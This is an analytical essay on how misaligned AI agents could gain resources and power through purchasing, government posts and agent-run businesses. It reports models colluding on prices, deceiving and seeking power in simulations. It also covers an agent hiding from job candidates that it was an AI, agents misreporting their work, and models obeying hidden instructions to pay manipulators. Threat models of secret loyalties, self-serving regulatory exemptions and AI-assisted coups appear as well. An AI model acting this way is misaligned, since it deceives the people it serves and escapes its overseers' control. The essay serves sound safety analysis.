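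An agent can also benefit from a supplier it doesn't control. A purchasing agent could favour warehouse software built on the same model it runs on, or sign a five-year contract with the company that hosts the agent. Either deal would make the agent harder to replace without any money going missing, because the firm would have to rebuild its warehouse system or break the contract. An honest agent might recommend the same deal because the products work well together, so an investigator would need evidence about the agent's reasons as well as the price.

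There is little evidence on how likely any of this is. METR searched for power-seeking agents at AI companies, where agents mostly write code and run experiments. The published experiments on buying and selling measure biases that an agent can have without a hidden goal.

### A preference for AI writing

In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) borrowed their method from studies of job discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical applications under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds. Instead of names, they varied who had written the sales pitch. They took products from an e-commerce site, had language models write new descriptions from the same facts, and asked models to recommend one of the two versions to a client. They presented each pair in both orders. Research assistants also chose between the versions, without knowing which text came from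 a model.

The team published an expanded version in PNAS in 2025, covering 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 film summaries. Five models each wrote descriptions, and each chose between the models' descriptions and human-written ones. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026) rebuilt the results from the stored counts of 21,828 valid choices. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while the human judges chose them 36% of the time. Averaged over every pairing of writer and chooser, the models chose the AI-written text for about 78% of products, 61% of abstracts and 63% of films.

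Models may prefer AI-written descriptions because they are better. The study used human judges to test this, and for products they disagreed with the models. The result for abstracts is less clear because, in the 2024 version, the judges also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, picking them in 60% of all their choices. Laurito and colleagues therefore concluded only for products that the models discriminated against humans. They said models might be "superhuman" shoppers who notice signs of quality that people miss, but thought it more likely that AI prose gives the models a good impression of whatever it describes. The human sample was small, and the judges were research assistants rather than real customers.

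The experiment also held almost everything else constant. The two descriptions shared the same underlying facts, and the model had instructions to choose even if the products were more or less identical. A logistics firm choosing between tyre bids can compare prices, warranties and delivery dates, and the experiment doesn't show that a well-written bid would beat a cheaper one. In procurement, the effect is most likely in close contests and on criteria such as "quality of proposal", where the buyer is mostly judging the text.

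Žatuchin also tested whether each model preferred its own writing. If so, misaligned copies of one model could steer contracts to each other without communicating, by favouring one another's bids. He did not detect such a preference. Models chose their own text about 2 percentage points more often than expected from the general pattern, with a 95% interval from about −1 to +5. The test would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 points but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. An earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues did find a gap of about 15 points when models chose between passages for answering a question. But a model's own passage also repeated information the model already had, so the models may have favoured passages that agreed with that information rather than recognised their own writing.

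The order of the options often affected a model's choice more than who wrote them. In the runs where Žatuchin could check, order alone decided a median of 40% of items. Some models chose the first option nine times in ten, while another nearly always chose the second. Whoever arranges the bids shown to an agent could therefore influence the result without changing their text.

By themselves, these biases would help a misaligned seller rather than a misaligned buyer. If an agent controlled a supplier, other firms' purchasing agents might favour its bids because of how they are worded, and it would need no accomplice inside those firms. Human competitors could have a model write their bids too, though Laurito and colleagues point out that paying for a good enough model would then be a kind of tax on taking part in the market. The models in both analyses are several generations old as of 2026,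 and Žatuchin's study re-examines the old choices without testing newer systems.

### Agents that keep prices high together

Collusion occurs when firms that should compete keep their prices high together, which they can do without meeting in secret. Suppose two tyre suppliers can each make €50,000 a month by charging a high price. One that undercuts the other might make nearly €100,000 this month, but if its rival then matches every cut, both will earn very little from then on. A supplier that expects retaliation and cares about next year's profits therefore does better by keeping its price high.

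In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested whether language models would collude on prices without being told to. They had GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms in a simulated market over hundreds of rounds. In each round, an agent saw earlier prices and its own past profits, read notes it had left for itself, and chose a new price. The agents could not message each other, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Prices still settled above the competitive level. When the instructions added that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales, prices were lower but still above that level. The agents often wrote in their plans that they wanted to avoid a price war.

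In that experiment, each agent did what its user asked, and the firms made extra profit at their customers' expense. Such agents could make the logistics firm pay more for its tyres without gaining any power themselves, so this case is closer to the institutional model than to the hybrid pathway.

A buying agent and a selling agent could also collude against both of their employers. They might agree on a bad price in one deal in return for computing power or information in another. Fish and colleagues could not observe this because their market used a formula in place of customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated without anyone intending it, but they shared a problem, whereas a buyer and a seller start with opposed instructions. To collude, a buyer and a seller would need a shared goal, which copies of one misaligned model might have, or a way to make each other keep a bargain.

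Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The customer agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them and paid. The best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but only when the search system showed them the right businesses. All the models tended to accept the first proposal, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable as offering better quality. Microsoft also had some businesses try to manipulate the customer agents, with methods ranging from fake credentials to instructions hidden in messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attempts, while GPT-4o and some smaller models sent payments to the manipulators.

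The buyers in the simulation were hasty and gullible, but showed no sign of conspiring with sellers. A misaligned agent that runs a supplier may find gullible buyers more useful than co-conspirators, because it can exploit them without revealing its goal to anyone. Both experiments used models that have since been replaced by more capable ones, which may be harder to fool but also better at keeping prices high.

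### How much buying agents do alone

Software has been closing deals with suppliers for several years. In an early pilot that *Harvard Business Review* described in 2022, Walmart used a chatbot from Pactum to negotiate with 89 suppliers, and it reached agreement with 64% of them. Walmart's staff had chosen the suppliers and decided beforehand which trade-offs between terms the chatbot could make. The chatbot could therefore adjust the price and payment terms within a set range, but it had very little control over what Walmart bought or from whom.

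An agent that may order any tyre under €5,000 has less authority over each purchase than a person who signs million-euro contracts, but it may have more freedom, since nobody looks at the individual orders. Figures on how many firms "use AI in procurement" combine firms whose agents draft orders for a manager with firms whose agents send the orders themselves. Companies also seldom publish the limits below which no person approves a purchase, so it is hard to establish what share of contracts agents award alone in 2026.

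Governments face stricter rules. According to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, the European Union's AI Act treats public-sector decision tools as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. Albania's government has promised to go furthest in handing procurement to AI, but the Act does not yet bind Albania, which wants to join the EU by 2030.

### Diella, Albania's AI minister

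In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Until then it had been a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100%" free of corruption. The article noted that the government had given no details of human oversight or of how it would protect the system from manipulation.

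The law never gave Diella that authority. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the decree approving the cabinet did not list Diella as a minister and made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting it up and running it, so formal authority over anything Diella did lay with him. Albania's constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a human being. CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025) reports that President Bajram Begaj avoided calling the appointment a ministerial post when journalists asked him whether it was unconstitutional.

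There is little sign that Diella had any real authority in its first months, though real authority is harder to trace. An IT specialist told DW in October 2025 that it was "just a chatbot". In February 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) quoted the same specialist as seeing no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In August 2026 the government still had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

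AKSHI, the agency in the tender-rigging case, developed Diella. In December 2025 a special court ordered measures against senior AKSHI officials, including house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises findings by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors accuse the officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. They also suspect that somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Authorities ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. As of August nobody had been indicted, and the development of Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

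The case shows how human corruption could continue through an AI buyer. Alfapress' *New York Times*, a repost of that newspaper's article, asks whether somebody could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption or to rely on false data. A purchasing system programmed this way would favour particular bidders without having a goal of its own, and its reputation for impartiality might discourage people from checking. AKSHI also had influence over the systems around Diella. In February 2026, while under investigation, the agency planned to seek bids to modernise the public procurement system, according to Vox News' *Under the scrutiny of SPAK, AKSHI predicts 47.7 million Euros in investments* (2026). At about 1.15 billion lek for the year, or roughly €12 million, it was the largest project on AKSHI's list.

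Rama's government presented a new model of centralised purchasing on 17 November 2026, according to Vizion Plus' *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that a video message in Diella's name claimed more than 3 million interactions with the public and 160,000 documents issued. Those figures describe its work as an assistant on the website and don't cover contracts. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* explains that AI will analyse risks and prepare documents under the new model, and Diella will manage a virtual file on each business so that companies no longer have to gather papers for every bid.

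Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, to handle a range of procurement processes. He said that the process would not stay closed off inside Diella, contrary to the original plan, and that anyone with concerns would be able to check it by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. This is a considerable retreat from the plan to have an AI system award every tender.

AI systems that only assist with buying may still have more influence than the word "assistant" suggests. A risk analysis can lead officials to reject a bidder, a draft specification can exclude one, and a company whose file contains an error may lose before anybody compares prices. All of this happens before the award, which is the easiest stage at which to require a human signature. Manual checks would give losing bidders a way to find such errors, if they can see the earlier stages as well as the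 final scores.

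## What would an agent gain from a position in government?

A purchasing agent at a logistics firm can spend only the firm's money, and a supplier who dislikes its terms can refuse to trade. A government can take money from people who never agreed to pay. It also decides who may open a bank or run a power station, prosecutes people who break its rules, and keeps some of its records secret by law. If people resist, it can use force through its police and soldiers. Firms have weaker versions of some of these powers, such as trade secrets and security guards, but only within limits the state sets.

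An AI agent could get close to these powers by advising officials, deciding individual cases, drafting rules, or operating security and military systems. How much it gained would depend partly on how many people the government still needed to carry out its decisions.

### Why governments have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies the institutional model to states. Besides votes, governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. States have reason to build schools when they need skilled workers and to extend political rights when they need motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to run the security services and has to worry that they might turn on him.

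Automation weakens each of these needs. If AI systems do most of the work, most tax revenue will come from the profits they generate. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue. These states need little from most citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Automated governments would also have fewer clerks who use discretion when applying harsh rules and fewer soldiers who might refuse an order. Elections could continue, but politicians might depend on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

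The comparison with oil states is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive a large income that doesn't depend on citizens' work. But Norway still needs human officials and soldiers, and the argument concerns states that might eventually need neither.

Human staff also matter to the hybrid pathway, because any of them could notice or obstruct a misaligned agent. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI appeals to governments partly because AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not build independent power bases or challenge authority as human officials can. A misaligned agent does not meet that condition, and a government that had replaced its clerks with AI to get more obedient staff would have fewer people who could notice the misalignment.

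### Advising officials

An adviser has no formal authority but has information and the attention of people in power. An agent that briefs a finance minister might read draft budgets and confidential tax files, and one that works for an intelligence service might read material that very few people are allowed to see. This secrecy would also protect the agent, because few people could check its account of the documents.

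In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar imagines a US president who proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. Economic models predict that this would cause a collapse and let China overtake the United States, and the proposal is quietly dropped. In her scenario, the AI systems involved subtly advance the interests of the company that built them. A misaligned system could give the same advice to advance a goal of its own.

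Experiments on persuasion provide some evidence about whether an AI adviser could change an official's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, paid online participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about a non-political topic.

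The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of people they faced. They beat randomly chosen people by 8.2 points, top performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had researched the issues in advance and could earn cash bonuses. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

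The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under those limits, compared with about 37 without them. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders made more inaccurate claims.

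No officials took part, and officials differ from these participants in ways that could make them easier or harder to persuade. The participants were talking to strangers and had little at stake, while a minister has colleagues and lobbyists who argue back. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 for people who knew less. Among participants the team contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

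But a minister doesn't have to stay convinced for ten months if she signs an order the same afternoon. She may also consult the same adviser every day, and the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. They show that current systems can persuade people who can't easily check a long series of claims, and a minister with half an hour to read a thick briefing is often in that position. They don't show how much an AI adviser would shift her decisions.

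An agent that summarises the evidence and lists the options for a minister may not need to persuade anyone, because it can leave out the option it dislikes. A minister with no time to investigate is in the same position as the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model.

### Deciding individual cases

Officials decide who gets a building permit, whose tax return to audit and which factory to inspect. An agent that made these decisions could advance its own goals without taking government money. If it needed computing power, it might approve a data centre quickly or choose not to audit a company that helped it. It could also threaten companies with audits to get favours from them.

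How long such an agent could continue depends on how quickly the administration corrects bad decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme is one measure of this. The scheme used software that applied a simple rule to the incomes of people who had received welfare payments, with no goal-directed AI involved.

Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight. The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* explains that the robodebt system compared those reports with their annual tax records and issued a debt notice, without human oversight, if it calculated that they had been overpaid. The system often averaged a person's annual income across the year to make this calculation, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

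Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while claiming. Her annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight of her claim. This method was unlikely to wrongly accuse people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their earnings vary.

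The department then demanded that recipients explain the difference. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) quotes the finding that the department did nothing to investigate discrepancies first. Some people undoubtedly paid money they did not owe because they couldn't disprove the debt.

*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a royal commission, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them faced demands to repay a total of almost A$752 million. JURIST reports 470,000 wrongful debts, though one person could have more than one. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, but it has a clear political purpose and came from the government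 that later replaced the scheme's creators.

Before Australia's Robodebt scheme issued its first debt notice, one department repeatedly told another that the plan might need a change in the law. The Australian legal magazine LSJ reports that these warnings came in January and February 2015. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not disclose how the scheme would use averaging, and the royal commission found the proposal misleading. The pilot began in April 2015, according to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

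By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts. Oversight agencies held several inquiries, and a tribunal rejected income averaging in many individual appeals, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The scheme continued anyway. In 2019 a recipient named Deanna Amato brought a test case in the Federal Court, and the government admitted that her debt was unlawful. In November 2019 it stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts, four years and seven months after the pilot began and almost three years after the criticism became intense.

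A misaligned agent might be stopped sooner than Robodebt was. Robodebt was a budget measure that promised to recover money, and ministers defended it. If an agent favoured its own data centre, no minister would be committed to the favour, and the agent might lose its post within days of discovery. However, Robodebt sent letters to hundreds of thousands of people who knew what they had earned, whereas an applicant who receives an undeserved permit has no reason to appeal. Such favours could continue for longer than Robodebt did if the agent granted few of them and harmed nobody who would investigate.

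### Drafting rules

Drafting rules gives an agent an unusually direct way to persist after a government dismisses it, because the rules stay in force until somebody changes them. An agent that decides cases, by contrast, can make no more decisions once it is dismissed. Suppose an agent drafts safety regulations for data centres and includes an exemption for "automated maintenance processes" that also covers unauthorised copies of itself. Once an official signs the regulations, inspectors have a legal reason to leave those copies alone, even after the government switches to another model.

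Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could make law so complex that people would need AI to understand it. This would also help a misaligned drafter, because if officials asked another copy of the same model what the exemption meant, that copy might make it sound harmless.

An agent would find it hard to hide a clause that benefits it in a major bill, because opposition legislators, lobbyists and lawyers read such bills for defects, and many of them are paid to find clauses that hurt their clients. Technical standards and internal guidance get much less attention, although they often determine how officials apply a law. The agent would also have to predict what would help it years later, and any exemption it wrote for itself might help its competitors just as much.

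### Force, and whose coup it would be

An agent that operated police or military systems could gain the means to prevent people from removing it. A court order to shut it down would have little effect if the agent controlled the only people or machines that could enforce the order. No government is known to have given an AI agent that much power. Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*, a commentary from May 2026, describes the US military's Maven Smart System as suggesting possible strikes without being fully autonomous. It cites an official's claim to *Wired* that the output of targets rose from fewer than 100 a day to more than 5,000 during the 2026 conflict with Iran. At 5,000 a day, a new target arrives about every 17 seconds. How carefully officers can check the targets depends on how many of them share the work.

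*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is the most detailed account of how AI could help someone seize a state, but it focuses on human leaders. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, and think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects. Three mechanisms could help these plotters, but some would be more useful than others to an AI acting for itself.

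One mechanism is an AI workforce loyal to a single person. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate, and obedient AI systems would remove that obstacle. This would give power to the leader and not to the AI systems, if they truly obey him. But if they only appear loyal, the leader will have already replaced the people whose cooperation a misaligned agent would otherwise need.

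The second mechanism is secret loyalty. An AI company's chief executive might have systems built that pretend to serve the public while serving him, and each generation could pass this loyalty to the next until armed forces deployed a system that had it. Almost the same thing could happen if the systems served an unintended goal instead of the executive. Investigators would then have less evidence to find, because there would be no human plotter who might have left messages or confided in a colleague. But an executive can choose a loyalty and test whether his systems have it, whereas an unintended goal would have to emerge from training in a form stable enough for many copies to cooperate and for successors to inherit.

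A small group might also have exclusive access to the most capable systems. This mechanism applies only indirectly to an AI acting for itself, since it wouldn't need anyone to give it access to its own abilities. But strict limits on who may use a system would mean fewer people could notice it behaving strangely.

Davidson and his co-authors think their threat models for human-led coups translate largely "like-for-like" to an AI takeover, and that audits for hidden loyalties and monitoring would help against both. The parallel is weakest on who would accept the new ruler. According to *AI-enabled coups*, a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A general can promise the other commanders posts in his government, and foreign states can recognise him as its head. An AI agent would probably need a human figurehead to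 make comparable promises, at least until machines had replaced most of the people it had to convince.

One commenter on the post imagines AI systems that let a leader believe he is in charge because this is convenient in international politics. The commenter also argues that a coup leader would be easy to betray, because he would have to trust his AI systems to seize power and couldn't rely on people to supervise them, since most people would oppose his plans. The commenter thinks that if the systems still handed him power, this would suggest that alignment had gone fairly well. Another commenter doubts this, because a misaligned AI that found humans useful during the coup might keep using them for some time afterwards.

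### What governments had delegated by late 2026

Announcements about AI in government often use "agent" for anything from a system that fills in forms to one that makes legal decisions. The United Arab Emirates has one of the most ambitious plans of any national government, with a target of moving half of federal services and operations to AI within two years, McMullen reports in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*. The first agents already work in areas from tax auditing to customer support, and every federal agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning. McMullen, who runs a technology company, doesn't say whether the tax agents can issue a binding assessment or only prepare one for a human auditor.

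Abu Dhabi also has plans for agents in government. In *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi*, Al Hammadi quotes partners at Deloitte, a consultancy that is presenting agents to the emirate's government. The partners say officials will remain accountable and higher-risk decisions should stay under meaningful human oversight.

Governments in the United States have many pilots of AI agents, but progress is uneven. In Federal News Network's *Power in modern automation* (2026), the Secret Service's chief information officer describes agents that could take some lower-level actions automatically and send higher-level ones to a person for approval. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* reports that Virginia has used agentic AI to scan regulatory documents and that Boston's chief information officer uses an agent to analyse city data for policymakers. More than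 half of federal agencies are planning pilots, but fewer than a third have a framework for overseeing agents, and fewer than a third have a documented procedure for shutting one down. According to MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*, Amy Gleason, who heads the US DOGE Service, said in November 2026 that employees at the Department of Health and Human Services still had no agents.

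These governments use or plan to use agents to advise, sort documents and take some minor actions, but none is reported to have given an agent the final say over a disputed legal right. Albania's Diella did not legally have that authority either. However, public reports cover permit offices better than intelligence agencies, and a secret deployment would not appear in the trade press.

### The official whose name is on the decision

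One might object that this distinction hardly matters, because a named official is legally responsible for the decision whatever software prepared it. The official can overrule the agent, and a citizen can challenge the decision in court, so on this view an agent in government can never have authority of its own.

That describes formal authority well, but an official's real authority depends on what they can check. Williams (2026), in *How AI could make governments more responsive*, points out that a reviewer can satisfy a requirement for human involvement while lacking the power, information or time to challenge the AI's output. Williams works for SAP, which sells software designed around human oversight, but the point applies whichever company's software a government buys. The Secret Service official's division between lower-level and higher-level actions raises a similar problem. People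 set the criteria in advance, but an agent that supplies the facts used to apply them can describe an important action as a minor one.

Ministers and senior officials were responsible for Robodebt throughout. Because of this, Amato's lawyers could take the government to court and the royal commission could later question the people responsible, which helped end the scheme and establish what had happened. But their responsibility did not prevent hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts. Personal responsibility can even delay correction, because an official who has signed ten thousand of an agent's decisions may be reluctant to look for mistakes among them.

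Williams recommends that governments give named officials real power to override or suspend a system, and keep complete records of what the system does. McMullen adds that those records should be independent of the company that supplied the agent. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into infrastructure behind a Services Australia statistics portal, and the agency didn't know until OpenAI told it in September.

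## Can AI agents run a business well enough to build up resources?

An agent in a ministry or a purchasing department depends on a budget that other people set and can cut. An agent that runs a whole company can earn its own money and use one year's profit to expand the business the next. That would give a misaligned agent far more resources to use for its own goal, but only if the company makes money.

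Most of the public evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses. It began with a simulation, then moved to a vending machine, a shop and a café. Andon explained its reasons when it launched its latest product (*Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises* reproduces the text in French). Its greatest worry in 2024 was that AI systems might acquire resources by running businesses without human help, because a misaligned one could amass money for its own goals.

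### Vending-Bench

Vending-Bench puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices and pays bills over tens of thousands of steps. Each step is easy, but staying consistent is hard because one misunderstanding can affect everything the model does afterwards. When Andon built the test in late 2024, all the models struggled to avoid getting stuck in loops. In one run, the best of them, Claude Sonnet 3.5, concluded that someone had hacked its bank account, emailed the FBI about a financial cybercrime and announced that the quantum state of the business had collapsed.

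In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat Andon's human baseline, and later models have raised the record since. The second version of the test adds adversarial suppliers and averages each model's result over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon calculated that a good strategy in this version would earn about $206 a day, or roughly $63,000 over the year. Models in late 2025 earned much less than that.

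Andon also runs Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several agents operate rival machines. They can trade, cooperate or start price wars, but each gets its own score, as AI Engineer notes. In results from August 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished a simulated year with an average balance of $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That figure isn't comparable with the $63,000, because agents in the Arena compete for the same customers.

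### Project Vend

In early 2025, Andon and Anthropic opened a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon's staff restocked the shop and posed as the wholesaler to the model, whose email tool could not send real emails.

The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold cola for $3 beside a staff fridge where the same cola was free. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When one of them questioned this, it announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days. Its worst loss came from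 buying many metal cubes and then pricing them below what it had paid.

According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit yet, even though staff regularly stepped in. One agent offered customers credit for its happy hour on terms that amounted to a loan at a terrible interest rate.

The second phase of Project Vend, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, went better than the first. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Claudius now had software for tracking customers and could always see what it had paid for an item. Anthropic also made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which was among the most useful changes. The business was still tiny, with sales so far of $2,649 against a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, according to one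 internal message.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, Seymour Cash, which was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so Anthropic suspects the shop may have become profitable despite Cash's management.

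People still did much of the work, including delivering goods, stocking shelves and rescuing the agents from bad deals. Claudius could not pay suppliers itself, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a human before every purchase. With this much help, a profit is weak evidence that the agents could have survived alone. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, whom Anthropic invited to test the system, manipulated their machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. An agent that customers can manipulate into giving away its goods will struggle to build up resources, whatever its goal is.

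### Andon Market and the Stockholm café

In April 2026, Andon moved from a fridge to a shop in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to open the shop and make a profit. It named the shop Andon Market, chose candles, games and books to sell, and hired two people. It also found painters online, gave them instructions by phone and paid them.

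SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon's founders signed the lease and helped with permits, which Luna sometimes struggled to handle. Andon, not Luna, formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay. The workers greet customers and restock the shelves, while Luna handles prices, orders and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

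How much Luna decides alone is disputed. In Fortune (2026), Andon's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, describes the company's businesses as having no human decision-makers. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day and consults its human "Board" only when it gets stuck. But a reporter from SFGate, a local news site, wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp its decisions, and one clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store". Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes both the reporter and the clerk. The post in Luna's name is the weakest of this evidence, since agents often misreport their own work.

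In its first weeks, Luna predicted a profit within three months, but KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that the founders thought this unlikely. The shop had lost about $13,000 by late April, according to bzh.life, a Ukrainian site relaying a Bloomberg report. By September, Luna's $100,000 was down to $60,000, an average loss of about $8,000 a month.

Part of the explanation is rent, which came to $37,500 over five months. An online shop would avoid that expense. But the SFGate reporter found that the shop's revenue was also far below the cost of running the AI model, which an online shop would still have to pay.

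Another Andon agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. The café took in more than $4,000 in its first fourteen days, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona sold 300 free-coffee vouchers to one customer for $952 and charged a start-up $317 to name a pastry after it for three months. But by mid-May the café had spent most of its budget of more than $21,000 and had taken in only about $5,700, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, which cites the Associated Press.

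Publicity probably inflates both sets of figures. Luna, the AI that manages Andon Market, made headlines in August when it decided to fire an employee, for lateness among other things. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, calls the shop a marketing tool for the start-up behind it. People visit Andon Market because an AI runs it, and a start-up may pay to name a pastry for the same reason. A café with an AI manager would not attract such customers once AI managers were common.

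### Pion

In September 2026, Andon began offering outsiders Pion, the platform behind these businesses. An owner sets a general direction, and agents do the work using email, a phone line, a web browser and bank accounts. The owner gets updates from a supervising agent, Andonos, and doesn't need to deal with the others, according to iXBT, a Russian technology site. Outsiders join through a waiting list, and Andon offers some teams grants to try the platform. The company acknowledges that the projects already running on Pion still lose money.

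At Anthropic's office, Claudius couldn't pay for anything. Luna got a credit card a few months later, and Pion's agents have access to bank accounts. Agents have gained more access to money even though the latest businesses still make losses. An owner who learns about the company only through Andonos is in the same position as the manager who approves orders based on the purchasing agent's own summaries.

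Andon says automated monitoring is its highest priority, and it has studied its own agents closely. An outside owner who bought Pion to save time has less reason to read the records. The first outside businesses will therefore be a harder test of supervision than Andon's own shops, where the founders are looking for misbehaviour.

### False statements and price-fixing

Andon divides worrying behaviour into mistakes, which it expects to disappear as models become more capable, and scheming, which it expects to get worse. Most of the problems in Project Vend were mistakes. For a time, the Sonnet 3.7 version of Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also claimed it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Neither falsehood could have made it any money.

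In the second phase, Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to agree with an engineer on a price for onions in January, until another employee told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, but dropped the idea when someone pointed out that it had no authority to hire. The agents stopped as soon as anyone objected, which suggests that they didn't know the law rather than that they planned to break it.

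Luna's job interviews are harder to classify. Luna did not tell some candidates at the start that an AI was interviewing them. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* summarises Andon's explanation that Luna withheld this when it judged that disclosure would make hiring harder. But when one candidate remarked that the interviewer's camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

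The clearest examples of strategic misconduct come from the Arena. Andon saw many models collude, deceive one another and seek power there, starting with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then changed its training methods, and Opus 4.8 was much less deceptive, though some of the newest models still collude and seek power. Distill Intelligence, a site that summarises company news, reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs.

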